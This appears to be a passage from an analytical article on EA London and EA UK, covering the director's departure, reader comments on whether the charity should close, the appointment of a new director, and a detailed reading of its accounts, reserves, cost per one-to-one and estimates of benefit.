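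The change he described did happen. Nash and lynn recalled that in 2015 London had only Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give, and some charities recommended by GiveWell. They estimated that by 2024, 200 to 300 people worked at EA-related organisations in the city. In 2017 EA London had hoped to become an incubator in the long term, and by 2025 another organisation was acting as one.

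Nash left one-to-ones off his list, although they took the largest share of his group's time. JD Bauman pointed this out in his reply. He thought first conversations were especially valuable for people who had not come to EA through a university group, and that one gifted organiser who held a few hundred a year might well justify a budget of 100,000. He was not sure how many such conversations EA UK had with newcomers, and Nash did not give a number in his post.

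Nick Laing asked how likely the community was to decline without a director, and said that maintaining a success might be dull but still worth paying for. He also wondered whether the north of England had more untapped potential. Another reader, who was about to move to the UK, suggested groups in Manchester, Glasgow, Birmingham and Belfast, and a network for lawyers.

Patrick Gruban, drawing on his experience at EA Germany, suspected that some national groups survive out of habit. Since EA UK seemed to hold its one-to-ones remotely, he suggested that a single organisation for Europe could do the same with one director and one set of systems, and hire contractors for particular countries or events. This extends Nash's case for the 2022 renaming, in which he argued that much of the support need not be local. But he also thought that people hesitate to contact a group that seems to belong elsewhere,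 and a European organisation would have that problem on a larger scale.

A commenter called Kestrel proposed keeping a smaller EA UK. According to the application material, donations were about 30% of costs without any fundraising, and Kestrel suggested hiring someone for as many hours as that would cover. If most of the cost was one full-time salary, this would pay for about a day and a half a week, less than the two days Nash would have worked in the leanest version of the 2018 plan. Failing that, Kestrel wanted the board to make sure volunteers could take over the organisation or restart it later.

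### Gergő Gáspár's appointment

The board kept EA UK open and by the end of March 2026 had announced Gergő Gáspár as the new director. According to Effective Altruism UK, Gáspár studied psychology and began organising a university group in Budapest in 2019. The group grew into a city group and then a national one, EA Hungary, and he went full-time in 2021. He founded AI Safety Hungary in 2022, later became a part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety, and co-founded Amplify, a marketing agency for organisations doing this kind of work.

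EA UK expected to hire one or two people within months for operations, community work and events, although it was not on CEA's list of groups with funding for 2026. Gáspár had recently written about strategy for local and national groups in general, and said his first priority was to consult widely and then apply the relevant parts to the UK. The board had therefore chosen a director before he had a detailed strategy for the country, and its announcement left Nash's question about what was missing largely unanswered. The board had also shrunk, from six trustees in the 2024–25 report to four on the Charity Commission register.

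The clearest sign of a new direction is EAGxUK, a conference planned for mid-September 2026. It was to last about two and a half days and host hundreds of people, far more than the small gatherings Nash had favoured since 2019. EAGxUK is one of a worldwide series of events affiliated with CEA's own conferences. EA UK advertised for someone to lead it, with applications closing on 16 March 2026. Effective Altruism UK's *Team Lead* describes a part-time post in charge of four or five people, working closely with CEA. Gergő was also recruiting organisers for admissions, content, production and communications.

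## What did EA London cost, and what could it show for the money?

Until the end of 2018, people in London paid for EA London's community building. According to Effective Altruism UK, most of these donors had been to the group's events or found its material useful. CEA has funded the work since 1 January 2019, although some individuals kept giving. Donors who came to the socials could judge from experience whether they were worth funding, while CEA had to rely on organisers' reports and its own enquiries. Everyone else can consult the charity's annual accounts, which combine the group's costs with a good deal of money that only passed through the charity.

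### Separating the group from the grants

The charity accepted donations meant for other organisations and passed them on, which it called regranting and later grantmaking. In 2021–22, for example, it sent £50,000 to One for the World, which asks people to give at least 1% of their income, and £27,709 to SoGive, which researches charities. Donors probably gave this way partly because UK charities can claim Gift Aid, a tax refund on donations. The trustees estimated that this work took less than 5% of staff and volunteer time, so it added little to the group's own costs.

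The Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Altruism UK* shows the charity's total income and spending, and the trustees' reports show how much of the spending went elsewhere.

| Year to March | Income | Spending | Passed on or paid for other projects | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £84,758 | £41,960 | £6,901 | £35,059 |
| 2021 | £52,757 | £69,371 | £10,695 | £58,676 |
| 2022 | £114,370 | £131,401 | £80,562 | £50,839 |
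| 2023 | £252,548 | £239,966 | £145,686 | £94,280 |
| 2024 | £140,984 | £138,780 | £29,800 | £108,980 |
| 2025 | £136,491 | £77,081 | £12,294 | £64,787 |

In 2022–23 the charity spent almost £240,000, including £93,320 directly on community building and £145,686 on grants. Half of the grant money went to two individuals and most of the rest to SoGive. Over the six years, about 41% of the charity's spending went to other organisations, people or projects.

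The remainders for 2021 and 2022 are still too high, because they include the cost of the employee who worked on Effective Altruism for Christians from August 2020 to June 2021. The trustees' figures for that project's reserves imply a budget of about £3,000 a month. If the project cost that much throughout, the London group itself cost about £35,000 in 2020–21 and £42,000 in 2021–22.

EA London cost roughly £35,000 to £42,000 a year with Nash as the only organiser. The lower figure is close to what CEA's default grant of $45,000 was worth in pounds. The cost more than doubled when Lynn Tan joined, to £94,280 and then £108,980, before falling to about £65,000 in Nash's last full year. Community building cost about £380,000 over the six years.

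The 2024–25 figure leaves out £3,000 for SoGive and £9,294 that the charity paid on behalf of the EA Good Governance Project, which had no bank account. Staff costs in that year's accounts are about £68,000, which is more than the figure itself, so some of the payments for the project were probably for staff. The trustees' estimate of how long their cash would last implies a cost of about £66,000 a year, which suggests that the figure is about right.

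### Figures that do not agree

The notes to Effective Altruism UK's 2022–23 accounts, filed with the Charity Commission, put staff costs at £87,687 in the list of spending but £63,370 in the note on employees, which covers salaries, social security and pensions. The charity did not explain the £24,317 difference, which could be pay for someone who was not formally an employee. The next year's accounts gave a third figure for 2022–23, £89,101, and changed that year's total spending to £240,420. These discrepancies make it unclear how much the two organisers were paid, though they don't change the cost of community building much.

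Another line in the 2022–23 notes shows £77,996 in grants from government or other charities, restricted to community building. The line doesn't name CEA, but the money was very likely CEA's, because the charity had no government grants and the trustees wrote that CEA was funding the work. If so, CEA paid for about 84% of community building that year. The charity covered nearly all of the rest by transferring £15,282 from its unrestricted funds.

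The same line is blank for 2021–22, although the trustees described CEA's funding as continuing. Either the charity recorded CEA's money as ordinary donations that year or it received none. The accounts therefore cannot show how much CEA gave London in total.

Some of the text seems to have been copied from year to year. The 2023–24 report gives that year as the start of the charity's relationship with SoGive, but SoGive had received £27,709 two years earlier.

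### How reserves changed the requests to CEA

The trustees aimed to keep enough money for two to six months of community building. They exceeded that target in the first full financial year of CEA funding, when the charity's income was twice its spending and its cash rose from £23,142 to £65,940. Effective Altruism UK attributed the excess to "unexpected income" but did not name the source.

The charity therefore paid its costs for January to March 2021 from reserves instead of asking CEA for a grant. It still had £32,978 in unrestricted cash at the end of March, enough for about nine months, and the trustees said they were applying for smaller grants. They gave the same explanation a year later.

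By then, however, the reserves may have been much smaller than the trustees thought. For March 2022, Effective Altruism UK reported £47,416 in unrestricted cash, enough to cover 12.4 months of the next year's budget. But the table in the same document shows only £29,197 in unrestricted cash, and £32,295 in the bank in total. The lower figure would have covered about 7.6 months of the budget, still slightly above the target. The charity also spent twice the roughly £46,000 that the budget implied for community building in 2022–23. At the actual rate of spending, £29,197 would have lasted less than four months.

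The reserves were back within the target range in 2023 and 2024, then rose sharply. Effective Altruism UK reported £99,430 available for community building, enough for about 18 months. It dated this balance to March 2024, but it had only £46,626 in the bank then, so the figure must be for March 2025. The trustees explained that a significant part was CEA funding for later periods. Much of the "money in the bank" that Nash mentioned when he argued for closing EA UK was therefore an advance for work the charity had not yet done.

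Because of these reserves, CEA's grant in a given year is a poor measure of what the group cost that year. In early 2021 CEA paid nothing while the group kept working, and in 2024–25 CEA paid for work that came later.

### What the group did with the money

EA UK published counts of its activities for two of the years.

| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on community building | £93,320 | £108,980 |
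| One-to-ones | over 450 | 426 |
| Events organised or supported | over 100 | 31 |
| Attendees | over 1,250 | 611 |
| Estimated cost per one-to-one | £62 | £77 |

The cost per one-to-one is a rough calculation. The trustees estimated that staff and volunteers spent 30% of their time on these conversations, and 30% of £93,320 is about £28,000. Dividing this by 450 one-to-ones gives £62 each. The same calculation for 2023–24 gives £77.

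Those figures leave out a share of strategy and administration, which took another 15% of the time. Spreading that cost across the group's other activities raises the two figures to about £73 and £90. The figures also exclude the value of time given by 25 to 35 volunteers. The 30% is doubtful, since the trustees used the same split four years running. If one-to-ones took 45% of the time, as the trustees estimated for 2020–21, they cost £93 and £115 each before overheads.

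Even so, the estimate is plausible. If both employees worked full-time in 2023–24, 30% of their hours would have allowed a little over two hours for each conversation, including preparation and follow-up. At around £100 each, the one-to-ones would be good value if even a few led someone to a much better job or a large donation. But the charity did not publish how many different people it spoke to, how many were new to EA, or what they did afterwards.

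Events changed much more than one-to-ones. The number of events fell by more than two thirds and attendance by half, while spending rose by 17%. Average attendance rose from about 12 to 20, so EA UK may have swapped many small meetings for fewer, larger ones. It may also have become stricter about which events it counted as "supported", since volunteers ran most of the subgroups. The trustees did not explain the fall. They allocated 30% of the time to events and subgroups combined in both years, which works out at about £22 per attendee in the first year and £54 in the second.

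There are no counts for 2024–25. The trustees reported only that EA UK "provided 1-1 coaching and organised events". Outsiders had most use for the numbers that year, because it was the last full year before the board had to decide whether to replace Nash.

### Two estimates of the benefit

The charity twice estimated the value in pounds of what the group had achieved. In February 2021 it valued the benefits of EA London's work in 2019 and 2020 at about £135,000, or 1.9 times the £72,000 cost. For 2022–23, Effective Altruism UK estimated benefits of £160,344, or 1.7 times the £93,320 cost.

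For the earlier estimate, the charity put a value on the group's contribution to each of the people who had benefited most, then added up the values. Unlike the surveys that misled Hilton in 2016, this method lets an assessor ask what a particular person did differently and why. It leaves out small benefits to many people, such as newsletter readers. The trustees thought they had been conservative and were fairly confident that the benefits exceeded the costs, so they decided to keep the group going.

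But the charity did not publish the assessment, even in aggregate, because it relied on personal and sometimes sensitive data. Readers in a small community might recognise someone from a job change or a donation, which is a good reason not to describe individual cases but a weaker one for withholding the number of people behind the total or the largest case's share of it. Hilton had published an assessment of his paid year, *Lessons from a full time community builder part 1 of 4*, with a section on data collection and a cost per pledge that readers could recalculate.

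Without those details, outsiders can't tell how the charity valued a career change in pounds. The method matters a lot even for donations. In 2017 the group valued 13 expected pledges at £55,000, or about £4,200 each. Someone who earns £50,000 and keeps the pledge gives £5,000 a year, or £65,000 over 13 years, which is about as much as the entire surplus in either estimate. So the surplus could represent about 15 pledges at the 2017 value, or 13 years of donations from one such person if the group takes full credit for them.

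The result also depends on how much credit the group takes. Suppose it claimed only 25% of the value of each case, because friends, books and other organisations had also played a part. If the right share were 13%, both surpluses would disappear. An assessor would struggle to tell 25% from 13% by talking to the person involved, who may not know either. Other EA organisations may also have counted the same people as their own successes.

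Hilton guessed that volunteers alone would have achieved a third of the benefit. If the charity had not already allowed for this in its estimate for 2019 and 2020, subtracting a third would leave £90,000, or 1.25 times the cost. The charity called its 2022–23 ratio a "counterfactual multiplier", so it presumably did try to remove benefits that would have happened anyway.

Effective Altruism UK described its 2022–23 estimates as subjective and warned that they involved significant uncertainties and many built-in assumptions. It nevertheless stated the benefit to the nearest penny, at £160,343.75.

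Both estimates make it credible that the group was worth more than it cost, particularly if the trustees were as cautious as they said. They are weaker evidence that it was a better use of money than the alternatives, such as giving the £93,320 directly to an effective charity. A ratio of 1.7 means the group did more good than such a donation only if each pound of estimated benefit was worth as much as a pound given to the charity, and the trustees did not say whether they had measured it that way. The estimates also cover only about half of the period from January 2019 to March 2025. The trustees repeated the earlier result for 2021–22 and published none for the last two years.

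### Who could check

The trustees were best placed to judge the group because they could see the bank account, question Nash and read the cases behind the 2021 assessment. But they were judging their own charity, and one of them, Hilton, had started the group. They also did not always catch mistakes even in simple figures, as the errors in the reserves show.

An independent examiner also checked the accounts each year, which is less thorough than an audit. The examiners looked for signs that the accounts did not match the charity's records or follow the required form, and reported no concerns. They did not have to decide whether the accounts gave a true and fair view, or whether the community building worked. In 2022–23 regranted money pushed the charity's income over £250,000, so the examiner had to belong to a recognised professional body.

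The charity filed accounts and an annual return with the Charity Commission. The 2022–23 accounts were 44 days late, while those for the other years from 2019–20 to 2024–25 were on time. The Commission's public entry lists the charity's income, spending, trustees and policies, but not what members did because of the group.

Only the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could compare London with the other groups it funded, using the reports it required from each of them. It could also stop the funding. CEA wrote in its review of 2020 that it had assessed 86 case studies from 2019, perhaps four for each of the about 20 groups it was funding at the time. But organisers supplied much of the evidence, and CEA was assessing a programme it had set up itself. It did not publish its assessment of London, apart from Joan Gass's remark that the group seemed especially strong.

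CEA's grant to London is also hard to find in the funder's accounts. The audited accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation, CEA's legal parent at the time, list grants of £425,084 to EA Germany and £394,047 to EA Netherlands in the year to June 2025. EA UK does not appear by name in that year or the one before. Its grant may be part of the £899,305 for "other Effective Altruism organisations" or the £1,168,525 for grants under £100,000.
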